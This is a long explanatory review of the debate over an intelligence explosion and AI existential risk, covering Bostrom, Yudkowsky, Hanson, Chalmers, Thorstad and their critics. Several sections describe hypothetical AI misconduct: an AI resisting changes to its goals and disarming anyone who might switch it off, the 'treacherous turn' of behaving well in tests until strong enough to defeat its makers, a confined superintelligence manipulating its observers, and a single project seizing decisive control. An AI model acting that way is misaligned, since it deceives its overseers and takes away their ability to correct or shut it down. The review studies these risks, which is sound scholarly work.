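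The argument so far favours haste, but reducing the risk of extinction matters more, because extinction would forfeit the whole future and a delay only its beginning. If civilisation were otherwise certain to last a billion years, each equally valuable, adding a 1 per cent chance of extinction would be as bad as losing 10 million of those years. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom argued that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. On the same assumptions, a ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by one millionth of a percentage point.

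This argument supports a pause only if the pause lowers existential risk. A pause could raise the risk if another catastrophe happened in the meantime or a reckless developer took the lead. Yudkowsky's 1999 plan would have passed Bostrom's test if Yudkowsky had been right that AI was safe and nanoweapons were close, because building AI quickly would then have been the way to prevent extinction. *Astronomical Waste* is about existential risk in general, so applying it to AI requires a separate argument that AI is a large part of that risk.

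Bostrom's conclusion also depends on the ethical assumption that creating additional happy lives is good in proportion to their number, whenever they occur. Total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of well-being, accept this. Bostrom points out that weaker versions of the assumption also support his conclusion, such as those that value friendship or noble character as well as happiness, or discount the distant future a little. But a large enough discount would defeat the argument, as would the belief that nobody loses anything by never being born.

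People who hold a person-affecting view, which here means counting only effects on those now alive, reach a very different answer. Bostrom says that if no one now alive would live to see the colonisation of space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of some six billion people. He considers this a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, so preventing it is very important, but not more important than everything else.

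If a singularity might end ageing within the lifetimes of people already alive, speed becomes much more valuable to person-affecting utilitarians. About 55 million people died each year in the early 2000s, while a one-percentage-point risk of extinction amounted to about 60 million expected deaths. If everyone who survived until the new technology arrived would then live equally long, a one-point cut in risk would justify only about a year of delay, compared with 10 million years on the total view. Bostrom didn't do this calculation in 2003, but he concluded that person-affecting utilitarians would have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of catastrophe. He returned to this problem in a 2026 paper.

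Later writers mostly remembered the part about extinction. The EA Forum Wiki's *Astronomical waste* notes that the phrase usually refers to the loss from never expanding into space, although Bostrom used it for the loss from expanding late.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on a single winner

An AI with bad goals is an existential threat only if it becomes powerful enough to overcome everyone else. In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated this possibility with the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts, which the institute later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

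Hanson asked readers to imagine an investor considering UberTool, a company that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements secret until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson agreed that tools often improve one another and that this drives economic growth, but he argued that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked what evidence would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success.

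Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. The team had a long head start in one of the century's most important technologies and a plan based on recursive improvement, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved it. Useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

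Hanson then listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. The gap widens when past wins make future wins easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows when competitors can copy one another, share technical standards or depend on one another for supplies. The first living things on Earth seem to have eliminated every rival form of life, but farming and industry spread more evenly. Hanson found this encouraging and attributed it mainly to information leaking more easily.

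Yudkowsky agreed with every item on the list. He added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement, and thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, his fuller statement on Read the Sequences, separates the things that get improved from the process that improves them. Natural selection produced cats and butterflies, but these did almost nothing to improve natural selection. Scientists build on earlier discoveries, but with the same kind of brain the first farmers had. A self-improving AI could rewrite the process that improves it, so Yudkowsky thought past growth rates were a poor guide to what it could do.

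One possible objection was that each further equal step in intelligence might take exponentially more work. Yudkowsky replied that natural selection had applied roughly constant pressure to human ancestors, yet the steps had not taken exponentially longer. That is some evidence about the steps up to human intelligence, but it can't show whether steps beyond that level get harder. Yudkowsky himself said such analogies supported qualitative predictions at best.

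Near the end of the debate, Hanson complained that the central claim still had little support. He understood Yudkowsky to be suggesting that a single AI might go from unimportant to capable of taking over the world in about a week. Hanson guessed that this would take some sixty doublings of capability, which meant one in less than every three hours. He thought hardly any specialist in AI or economic growth would expect growth that fast.

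Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether a single winner would be bad. Hanson worried that people who expected one would treat technological competition as total war. *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky, 2008) called that description unfair. It imagined a benevolent superintelligence that sets up better rules for the world, fades into the background and vanishes when people no longer need it. Even in this gentler scenario, everyone else would have to trust the people who built the machine.

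Hanson and Yudkowsky did not persuade each other. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) thought Hanson had won. Caplan accepted Yudkowsky's warning that a machine with the wrong goals might hide them until it was almost certain to win, but he rejected the idea of rapid capability gains. Engelbart's failure is a good reason to doubt that a clever head start is enough. It is weaker evidence about a system that can improve the researcher as well as the tools, because Engelbart's tools did not change his engineers' brains.

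If Hanson is right, many systems will advance together, and governments can limit the danger by keeping information flowing and breaking up monopolies. Sharing information freely is much riskier if Yudkowsky is right, because it helps careless projects reach the threshold, and the goals of the first system to cross it may decide everyone's future.

### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Critics complained that the institute had never set out its case properly. One of them, Ben Goertzel, was its director of research from 2007 to 2010. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel), he accepted that advanced AI might be an existential risk but rejected the stronger claim that building it without a proof of safety would very probably end the human race. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear logical argument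 for this claim.

The philosopher David Chalmers supplied part of one in 2010. He wrote AI for a machine at the human level, AI+ for one more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for superintelligence. Thorstad quotes his standard for the last of these, a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is "beyond a mouse". Chalmers argued:

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
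2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create more intelligent ones. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades.

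Chalmers gave two reasons for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to build a working copy. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Some methods are easy to extend. People can improve the code of an intelligent program, or train a trained system further. Having children also produces human intelligence, but parents can't easily extend that method to produce greater intelligence. Chalmers expected the first AI to come from an extendible method, although he recognised that copying a brain might produce only a faster mind, without showing anyone how to design a better one.

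The explosion comes in the third premise, which depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its human designers and is the best machine they could design. The thesis then implies that it can design a machine at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. That machine can do the same, and after 49 such steps the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designers.

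But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, intelligence levels off at about 21 per cent above the human level. There is no explosion, even though every machine is still better than the one before, as Good expected.

Chalmers defended the thesis by suggesting that small differences in ability can have large effects on what people design. His example was Turing, who by most measures was not vastly more intelligent than the average person, yet helped to invent the computer, while most people invent nothing important. But Turing was working on a young problem that still had easy discoveries to make, so the example doesn't show that equal gains in ability keep producing equal gains in what people design.

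It is also unclear what "10 per cent more intelligent" means. Chalmers therefore offered a version that doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. It requires only some ability that helps a system create successors with more of that ability, and a correlation between that ability and others that people care about, such as scientific skill. The argument now depends on that correlation, which may not hold, since a machine could become superb at designing its successors without becoming much better at politics or war.

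Chalmers sorted the obstacles into three groups:

- Structural obstacles would make the premises false. Intelligence might have a ceiling, for instance, or returns might diminish.
- Correlation obstacles would stop the ability to design machines from bringing other abilities with it.
- Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters proper. They include wars and shortages of resources, and also motives, since people might ban the research or the machines might not want to build successors.

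Chalmers took the motivational defeaters especially seriously. Joy's relinquishment would be one, so a person can accept every premise and still campaign to prevent an intelligence explosion.

Chalmers also considered keeping the process safe by giving the machines good values, or by confining them to a simulated world and watching how they behaved. Like Vinge, he saw that a confined superintelligence could manipulate the people observing it, while a perfectly sealed system would be useless. He still thought simulated worlds were a sensible place to start, because people could study the early systems before deciding whether to release any.

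Even if every premise is true, the argument does little to show that safety work is urgent, because an explosion that begins in two hundred years and takes decades would leave plenty of time to prepare. To justify working on the problem in 2010, advocates also had to show that the process might be fast.

### Bostrom's equation for takeoff speed

Bostrom tried to do that in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wrote the speed of improvement as a fraction:

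dI/dt = O/R

I is the system's intelligence and t is time. O is optimization power, the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system. R is recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. A large team working on an easy problem makes much faster progress than a small team working on a hard one.

The effort to improve an AI system comes from the system itself, the project building it, and the rest of the world. At first the system contributes almost nothing. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which it contributes more than everyone else combined. After that, the system supplies most of the effort, so each improvement to it noticeably increases the total.

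What happens next depends on recalcitrance. In Bostrom's first example, the AI supplies all the effort (O = I) and recalcitrance stays at a constant value k:

dI/dt = I/k, which gives I = Ae^(t/k)

Here A is the starting level. This is exponential growth.

For his second example, Bostrom assumed that a constant outside effort, c, had been doubling the system's capability every 18 months before the crossover. This was roughly in line with past progress in hardware and software. If constant effort produces exponential growth, the problem must be getting easier, with recalcitrance falling in proportion as intelligence rises. In suitable units, R = 1/I. At the crossover the AI adds its own effort to the outside effort, which gives:

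dI/dt = (c + I)I

This equation produces the hyperbolic curve that Thorstad criticises, which reaches infinity 18 months after the crossover.

In this model, the time from the crossover to infinite capability always equals the doubling time before the crossover. It is 18 months here because capability was assumed to be doubling every 18 months, and a ten-year doubling time would give ten years. The result depends even more on the assumption that recalcitrance keeps falling. The cases in the table have the same crossover and outside effort, and differ only in how recalcitrance changes afterwards.

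| Recalcitrance after the crossover | First doubling | Level at 18 months | Time to a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps falling as intelligence rises | 7.5 months | infinite | just under 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 3 times | 13.5 years |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | 15.4 months | 2.1 times | about 2,100 years |

The three cases look similar for the first few months and then differ by centuries. Someone with only an imprecise measurement of the first doubling would have trouble telling whether the next decade would bring a superintelligence or a modest improvement.

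Bostrom offered several reasons to expect low recalcitrance around the human level. Researchers might be missing a single insight, and the system could leap ahead once they found it. If software were the last obstacle, there might already be enough computers to run the finished program at great speed or in many copies. A machine that learned to read could also absorb a large share of human knowledge quickly. These are reasons to expect a jump, but a system could gain most of these benefits only once. They don't show that improvement would keep getting easier through the ten doublings needed for a thousandfold increase.

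The claim that past effort had been constant is also doubtful. Thorstad objects that chipmakers kept Moore's law going only by putting vastly more labour and money into research. Bostrom presented both examples as illustrations. He was more confident that feedback after the crossover would make takeoff faster than it would otherwise be, and that claim is much easier to defend.

### From a fast takeoff to alignment in advance

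Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. His 18-month example is moderate by this definition. According to Thorstad, Bostrom argued that a fast or moderate takeoff was highly likely.

Bostrom then compared the length of the takeoff with the leader's head start. He looked at past technological races, in which the second country usually followed within a few months or years. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite about four months after the Soviet Union. If takeoff lasts days, a lead of a few months is enough for one project to finish before the next begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

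In the 18-month model, a small lead could grow. If a second project follows the same curve three months behind, the leader is about 1.6 times as capable as its rival a year after the leader's crossover. When the leader reaches a thousand times its starting level, the rival has reached eight times. With constant recalcitrance, the same three-month lead makes the leader only about 1.2 times as capable as its rival after 18 months. These calculations assume that the rival learns nothing from the leader. If it can copy or steal the leader's methods, as Hanson would expect, the gap shrinks in every case.

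A project that gets far enough ahead would have enough power to dominate the world completely, which Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. If it used that power, the result could be a singleton, a world in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level. A human government with such an advantage might hold back. The United States did not conquer the world during its four years as the only nuclear power. Bostrom thought an AI would have fewer reasons for restraint, since it might not share human scruples or have to worry about disloyal officials.

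A singleton's actions depend on its goals. On this point, Bostrom developed the conclusion that Yudkowsky had reached a decade earlier. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He also argued that very different goals would lead to some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, resisting changes to those goals and acquiring resources. For example, a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have a reason to disarm anyone who might switch it off.

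Bostrom argued that the obvious safeguard, testing the machine first, could fail because of what he called the treacherous turn. A weak AI with bad goals has a reason to cooperate, because its makers would otherwise shut it down or change it. That reason disappears once the AI is strong enough to defeat them. An AI with good goals would also cooperate, so developers can't tell the two apart by their good behaviour in tests if the machine understands its situation. This problem does not depend on a fast takeoff, but a fast takeoff makes it worse, because developers would have little time to study machines that are clever enough to deceive them and still too weak to defeat them.

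Together, these steps explain why Bostrom wanted people to solve alignment in advance. A fast takeoff leaves no time to start the research once the danger is obvious. Nobody can correct a singleton that resists correction, and tests on weaker machines may be falsely reassuring, so the first attempt would have to succeed. The argument is weaker if takeoff is slow or several systems have similar power, because people might then survive a failure and learn from it.

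He wanted people to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, so that discoveries came in the order that made the transition safest. He did not conclude that everyone should work on AI safety immediately, but he suggested that his fellow philosophers postpone some of the eternal questions and help with the more urgent problem of AI safety, since a successful superintelligence could answer those questions later.

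This case for early work doesn't depend on superintelligence arriving soon. Yudkowsky wrote in *The Value Loading Problem* (2015) that being concerned about superintelligence did not mean he expected it soon. If the research would take longer than the explosion, it has to start before the explosion does, whenever that is. However, someone who expects the explosion in two centuries could reasonably spend the money on something else first.

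The institute chose its research accordingly. In a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2013) recorded, Yudkowsky said that civilisation didn't seem to be handling friendliness on its own. His strategy was to bring together people who could map the theoretical problems and then find the money to pay them. From 2013 the institute concentrated on mathematics, which it could do without a dangerous machine to study. But as Legg had pointed out five years earlier, this meant nobody knew whether the theory would fit the machines that people eventually built. By 2020, according to MIRI, its leaders had become pessimistic about whether their own research or the wider field's would produce results in time.

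## 2009–2024: Objections to the growth assumptions

While the Singularity Institute worked on making a self-improving machine friendly, many leading AI researchers doubted that any machine would improve itself fast enough to escape its makers' control. Most of their objections were about growth, so they could accept that machines might one day match or surpass people and still deny that an intelligence explosion would follow.

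### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked a group of prominent researchers to consider the field's long-term effects on society. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the machine learning researchers Andrew Ng and Tom Mitchell. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar, in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the risks of modifying genes in 1975, during a moratorium on some of their own research. The AI researchers saw nothing so urgent in their field, whose progress many of them found disappointing.

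In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported that the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion or any large-scale loss of control. Panellists complained that futurists, science-fiction writers and the general public dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked nearer problems. The panel suggested telling people how unlikely those outcomes were and turning attention to privacy, systems that can explain their reasoning, criminals and hostile governments using AI in malware, and who should pay when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake.

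The interim report gave almost no argument for the panel's confidence. It also recommended research that Yudkowsky would have welcomed, on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave so that they produce fewer surprises. Some panellists wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was. The sceptics therefore supported some safety research, although they did not see an emergency.

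That judgement lasted about five years. In a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no need for immediate action and had found warnings from outside the field alarmist. He said the mood had since changed among a good fraction of AI researchers, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced that long-running study of AI's effects back to the panel.

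### Allen's brake and Walsh's six arguments

In 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces long extracts from both sides. Allen objected that laws like Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns "work until they don't". He argued that faster computers would not be enough without much better software, and that writing this software required a scientific understanding of human cognition, which had barely begun. He expected a "complexity brake": the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step.

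Kurzweil replied that the trend in computing had already outlived several technologies. He also thought Allen overestimated the brain's complexity. He argued that the genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information, so most of the brain's 100 trillion connections must come from repeated patterns.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* reconstructs Allen's argument and finds its support too qualitative to assess, because progress described as "slow" could still be fast enough to produce a singularity by a given date. Allen considered three ways to get the necessary software: understanding the brain, copying it, or building something equivalent from scratch. He dismissed the third largely because AI research seemed so far from achieving it. Language models have since made a lot of progress that way, with little help from neuroscience.

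Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, conceded much more. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and doubted only that its intelligence would then run away. He gave six arguments:

- Speed is not intelligence. A dog that thinks faster still won't play chess.
- Nothing marks out human intelligence as the level at which growth takes off.
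- Getting better at a task differs from getting better at improving. Deep learning had transformed speech recognition without improving deep learning, which people still had to do by hand.
- Returns diminish, so endless improvements can add up to a finite total.
- Intelligence may have limits, physical or otherwise, that lie not far above our own.
- Some problems grow in difficulty faster than exponentially, and no computer can solve certain others at all.

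The argument about self-improvement is the most relevant to an intelligence explosion. It is also the most likely to become outdated, because it was an observation about the systems of 2016. A program that recognises speech cannot change its own learning algorithm, but a program that writes software might be able to.

The other arguments show that an explosion is not inevitable, which is all Walsh claimed. A machine doesn't have to solve the hardest cases of every problem to outwit people, who can't solve them either. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls the arguments far from conclusive. It answers the argument about the dog by suggesting that powerful mental representations could make a machine's thinking better as well as faster. It answers the one about limits by citing Bostrom's suggestion that a machine might think up to a million times faster than a human. Speed alone wouldn't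 give a dog new abilities, but it could let an engineer do a career's work in an afternoon. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Yampolskiy reviewed all six arguments and reached a position close to Walsh's, though he thought a singularity more likely than not.

Walsh still wanted planning to start at once, but his doubts about the singularity led him to focus on AI's effects on jobs and war.

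### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad opens his 2024 paper with the AAAI panel's complaint and then gives the argument the panel left out. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he objects to the claim that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude.

He first argues that sustained growth of this kind would be extraordinary, so its advocates need extraordinary evidence, and people should give the hypothesis a low probability until they produce it. How low depends on what counts as ordinary growth. A reader of Nicholas Kruus's *Summary* of the paper replied that, on some analyses, the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the very long run, so it would be unsurprising if it continued to do so. Sceptics dispute that history, and the failed population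 forecast for 2026 shows that such patterns can end.

Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. He cites three cases. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept Moore's law going, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold. Replacing human researchers with machines would not remove the difficulty, because it lies in the problems themselves. Thorstad allows that machines would be better at holding large amounts of knowledge, and the need to do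 so is part of what slows people down.

His third reason is bottlenecks. Suppose a process takes ten hours, and one of those hours can't be shortened. Even if engineers eliminate the other nine, the process becomes only ten times faster. AI research has many steps that may be hard to speed up, such as mining materials, building factories and generating electricity, and a single slow step is enough to hold back the rest. In a discussion of Riley Harris's *Summary* of the paper, one reader objected that AI developers can often replace a scarce input with another. If data is scarce, they can write algorithms that need less of it or use computing power to produce more. That works for some shortages, but factories would still take time to build.

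Even with a tenfold limit, research could complete a year's progress in about five weeks, which would count as an intelligence explosion in the weaker sense that Chan and colleagues use. Only a much tighter bottleneck than the one in the example would rule that out.

Thorstad's fourth reason is that physical limits end most periods of rapid growth. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom. Packing more of them together takes more energy and produces more heat, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Kurzweil would expect engineers to switch to another technology. Thorstad accepts that they sometimes can, but expects growth to slow while they look for one. Physics must limit growth at some point, but it is hard to know whether that point is just above human ability or far beyond it.

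Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He relies on a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In every case, computing power rose exponentially while performance rose only linearly. Thorstad adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits went from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Anyone who thinks intelligence grows in proportion to hardware has to accept that computers became 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years.

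This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the shape of a curve depends on the scale. Walsh had already noted that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which 400 extra points multiply a player's odds against the same opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade is improving linearly by its rating and exponentially by its odds. Neither number measures how much AI research the program could do. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, the ethics writer Magnus Vinding makes a comparison that depends less on the choice of scale. He points out that computing power grew exponentially for decades while economic growth stayed fairly steady or even declined a little. This supports the idea that something other than computing was limiting economic growth.

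The five reasons also overlap. Moore's law provides evidence for three of them, and Thorstad himself says that attributing slow performance gains to harder problems would only move the difficulty elsewhere. Multiplying five separate discounts would therefore count some evidence twice.

### Chalmers's single example and Bostrom's trend

Thorstad then asks whether the two best-known philosophical arguments overcome these doubts. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with the example of Turing. Thorstad calls this local evidence, because it covers only one point near the start of a long curve, while the thesis has to hold at every step.

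He also objects that the example confuses intelligence with skill at design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but designed nothing comparable. Turing's computers also had no obvious ability to design further machines, so the example doesn't contain even one full cycle of the loop.

Bostrom derived his hyperbolic curve by assuming that roughly constant effort had been doubling the capability of AI systems every 18 months. Thorstad thinks this misreads the history of Moore's law in two ways. The effort grew eighteen-fold, and the doubling was in hardware, which is not the same as intelligence. He concludes from these corrections that systems have been getting harder to improve and that Bostrom's equation would not yield even exponential growth.

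The correction about effort achieves surprisingly little without the one about intelligence. If chips doubled in capacity every two years from 1971 to 2014, they went through 21.5 doublings while the effort each one required rose eighteen-fold. That is about 14 per cent more effort per doubling. Now imagine that AI systems running on those chips did all the research, and that twice the capacity meant twice the research. Each doubling would then double the available effort while making the next one only 14 per cent harder. It would take 57 per cent as long as the one before:

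24 months, 13.7 months, 7.9 months, 4.5 months, …

The whole infinite series would take less than five years. In Ord's equation, p would be about 1.8 instead of Bostrom's 2, so growth would still be hyperbolic. The result ignores the time needed to build factories, so it is not a forecast for chips, but it shows that even an eighteen-fold fall in productivity is compatible with acceleration.

### Whether effort can outrun difficulty

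Growth economists have long built falling productivity into their models, and Thorstad acknowledges that several models of explosive growth do so too. In the comments on Harris's *Summary*, one reader cited a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu showing that growth can be hyperbolic despite strongly diminishing returns, provided that AI can do most economically useful work and people can turn extra output into more AI workers. Another participant replied that Thorstad had never called diminishing returns decisive, since anyone can offset them by assuming faster growth elsewhere, but had complained that nobody had given good reasons for that assumption.

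The disagreement is therefore about whether research effort grows faster than research difficulty as AI improves, which is something researchers could measure. They now express this as the returns to research effort, or r, and have recently tried to estimate it for AI software.

Thorstad's point that hardware is not intelligence still holds, since twice as many chips might make an AI system only slightly cleverer. But they could also run twice as many copies of it, and the reader of Kruus's *Summary* who raised the history of the world economy argued that running more copies is enough. If AI research keeps making the equivalent of a researcher's year of work cheaper, the amount of research could grow hyperbolically without any single system becoming a genius. AI could then produce a thousand times as much intellectual work, even if no machine ever became a thousand times as intelligent as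 a person.

The dispute depends partly on how much copies of an AI would add to research. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini presented *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to Thorstad that he wrote with Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought. A commenter objected that identical copies would share blind spots, while science advances through disagreement between people with different training. Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine a machine that duplicates Ava, a talented researcher. He argued that a company that keeps hiring engineers has to settle for less able ones, but every copy of Ava would be as good as the first, and the copies could learn different specialities. The commenter agreed about the first few Avas but expected a company full of them to become "a literal groupthink factory".

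In the chip example, if ten times as many copies did only twice as much useful research, each doubling would take about 93 per cent as long as the last, and the whole series would take about 28 years instead of under five. Governments could pass many laws in that time. Evidence about how well large teams of AI researchers work together therefore bears on how urgent safety work is.

### A short explosion

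Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish the strong singularity hypothesis that Thorstad attacks from a weaker one, which they argue is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. The talk abstract *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly argues that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement might still quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety.

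Readers of Kruus's *Summary* asked why growth had to be "sustained", when a few days might be enough. Thorstad replied that a short burst would resemble the growth of world population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. One of these readers thought the break would come when humans stopped being the most intelligent agents, regardless of how growth continued afterwards.

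Thorstad's standard is reasonable for deciding what counts historically as a "singularity", but safety planners need a different one. Suppose AI research speeds up tenfold for a year and then returns to its old pace. People would face the systems they had expected in a decade, with tests and laws designed for the present. Whether that is dangerous depends on what those systems can do. None of the five reasons rules out such a speedup, and Thorstad himself says that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

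### What Thorstad's doubts change

Thorstad discusses people who hope to escape death by having their minds uploaded to computers. Companies already offer to freeze bodies or preserve brains until that becomes possible. The procedures are expensive, and some people might consider undergoing them while still alive, which would kill them. If the singularity is decades further off, or never comes, the company is more likely to close or its method to prove useless. Doubts that a singularity is near also make it much less urgent to pass "windfall clauses", which would oblige AI companies to share extreme profits, though Thorstad still considers these clauses important.

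Thorstad's doubts weaken two parts of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's case. If superintelligence emerges slowly, rivals have time to catch up, and one project is less likely to dominate the world. If it never far exceeds human abilities, it may also be unable to overpower people. He presents this as a reason to worry less about existential catastrophe only to the extent that the worry came from the singularity. People who fear a short intelligence explosion, or who always feared AI for other reasons, have less to reconsider. Thorstad also sets three hurdles for newer arguments that don't rely on a singularity.

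### From "unlikely" to "low priority"

Thorstad calls the singularity improbable but doesn't estimate its probability. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a forum post from 2011, cited diminishing returns and scarce resources to argue that the probability was not clearly above 1 per cent.

Even if that is right, AI safety could still deserve high priority, depending on how much research reduces the risk. If an intelligence explosion has a 1 per cent chance of happening, and a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone if it does, the risk is one in a thousand, or 8 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. If a billion dollars of safety research removed a hundredth of that risk, it would save 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. A charity that can save a life for $5,000 would be the better choice. But if the same research removed a tenth of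 the risk, it would save lives at $1,250 each, far less than the charity spends.

These figures are invented, but they show that the usefulness of the research matters as much as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because a tenfold difference in either estimate changes the answer tenfold. Sceptics have written much more about the growth curve than about what an extra researcher could achieve.

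Thorstad's fishing pond analogy also applies to safety research. If researchers find the easiest ideas first, a field that few people have worked on still has easy ideas left, and its first million dollars should achieve more than its thousandth. A 1 per cent risk can therefore justify a small field while giving little reason to make safety the world's leading cause. The AAAI panel recommended something quite close to this.

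### Small probabilities and large stakes

The calculation above counts only people now alive. Add the future generations in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* and sceptical estimates of the probability almost cease to matter. Vinding's critique provides a good test, because his own estimate is so low. He was answering Lukas Gloor, who argued that altruists should focus on AI because a superintelligence with stable goals might control the future for millions of years. Vinding divided Gloor's case into eight steps and multiplied rough probabilities for each:

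| | Probability of the whole chain |
|---|---|
| Gloor's view, as Vinding imagines it | 0.77 |
| 75 per cent for each step | 0.1 |
| 50 per cent for each step | 0.004 |
| Vinding's own view | 0.00000004 |

The numbers are illustrative, and the method is biased toward low estimates because splitting an argument into more steps tends to make it look less likely, and the chain leaves out other ways to reach the same disaster. But if 10³⁸ lives per century are at stake, as Bostrom calculated, even the lowest figure, a chance of 4 in 100 million, leaves 4 × 10³⁰ lives per century in expectation. Someone who accepts that reasoning could concede every objection to the growth assumptions without changing their priorities.

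Critics call this reasoning Pascalian, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it wise to believe in God. They worry that it would justify almost anything. It would imply, for example, that if a stranger demands your wallet and promises 10⁵⁰ happy lives in return, you should give it to him rather than to a charity, unless you are extraordinarily sure that he is lying. The reasoning doesn't even reliably favour safety work, because there is also some tiny chance that safety research will help a reckless company build a dangerous machine sooner. When the stakes are this large, the decision depends on whether that chance is bigger than the chance that the research prevents a disaster, and nobody can estimate either well enough to say.

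Gloor anticipated the Pascalian objection and replied that smarter-than-human AI needs no new physics. Vinding answered that a Bugatti in the Stone Age would not have broken the laws of physics either. He is right that something possible can be far from likely. But the Pascalian objection applies to minute probabilities, and it loses its force well before the probability reaches 1 per cent. People routinely insure their homes against smaller risks than that. For anyone who puts the danger at one in a thousand or more, ordinary cost-benefit reasoning is enough to take it seriously, and adding astronomical numbers mostly makes the answer insensitive to evidence.

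Another objection concerns the stakes. According to a forum *Summary* of another of Thorstad's papers, he doubts that humanity is passing through a brief "time of perils" after which the risk of extinction will fall. In a simple model where every century carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries, counting this one. Removing this century's risk altogether raises that to five. If the risk is 1 per cent, the figures are 99 and 100. In both cases complete safety now gains exactly one century, because later dangers remain. That is a large gain, but far less than the billions of years in Bostrom's calculation.

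Believers in a singularity reply that a well-aligned superintelligence would itself reduce the later risks. The astronomical argument then depends on AI becoming very capable, so doubts about how far AI can improve become relevant again.

### The cost to other causes

In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted that people might build superintelligent machines within a century, but said this possibility did not remove the need to deal with war, poverty, disease and climate change. Few advocates of safety work would say that it did. The dispute is about where the next dollar or career should go, since money and researchers devoted to a hypothetical intelligence explosion are unavailable for other work, such as supplying malaria nets that could save children this year.

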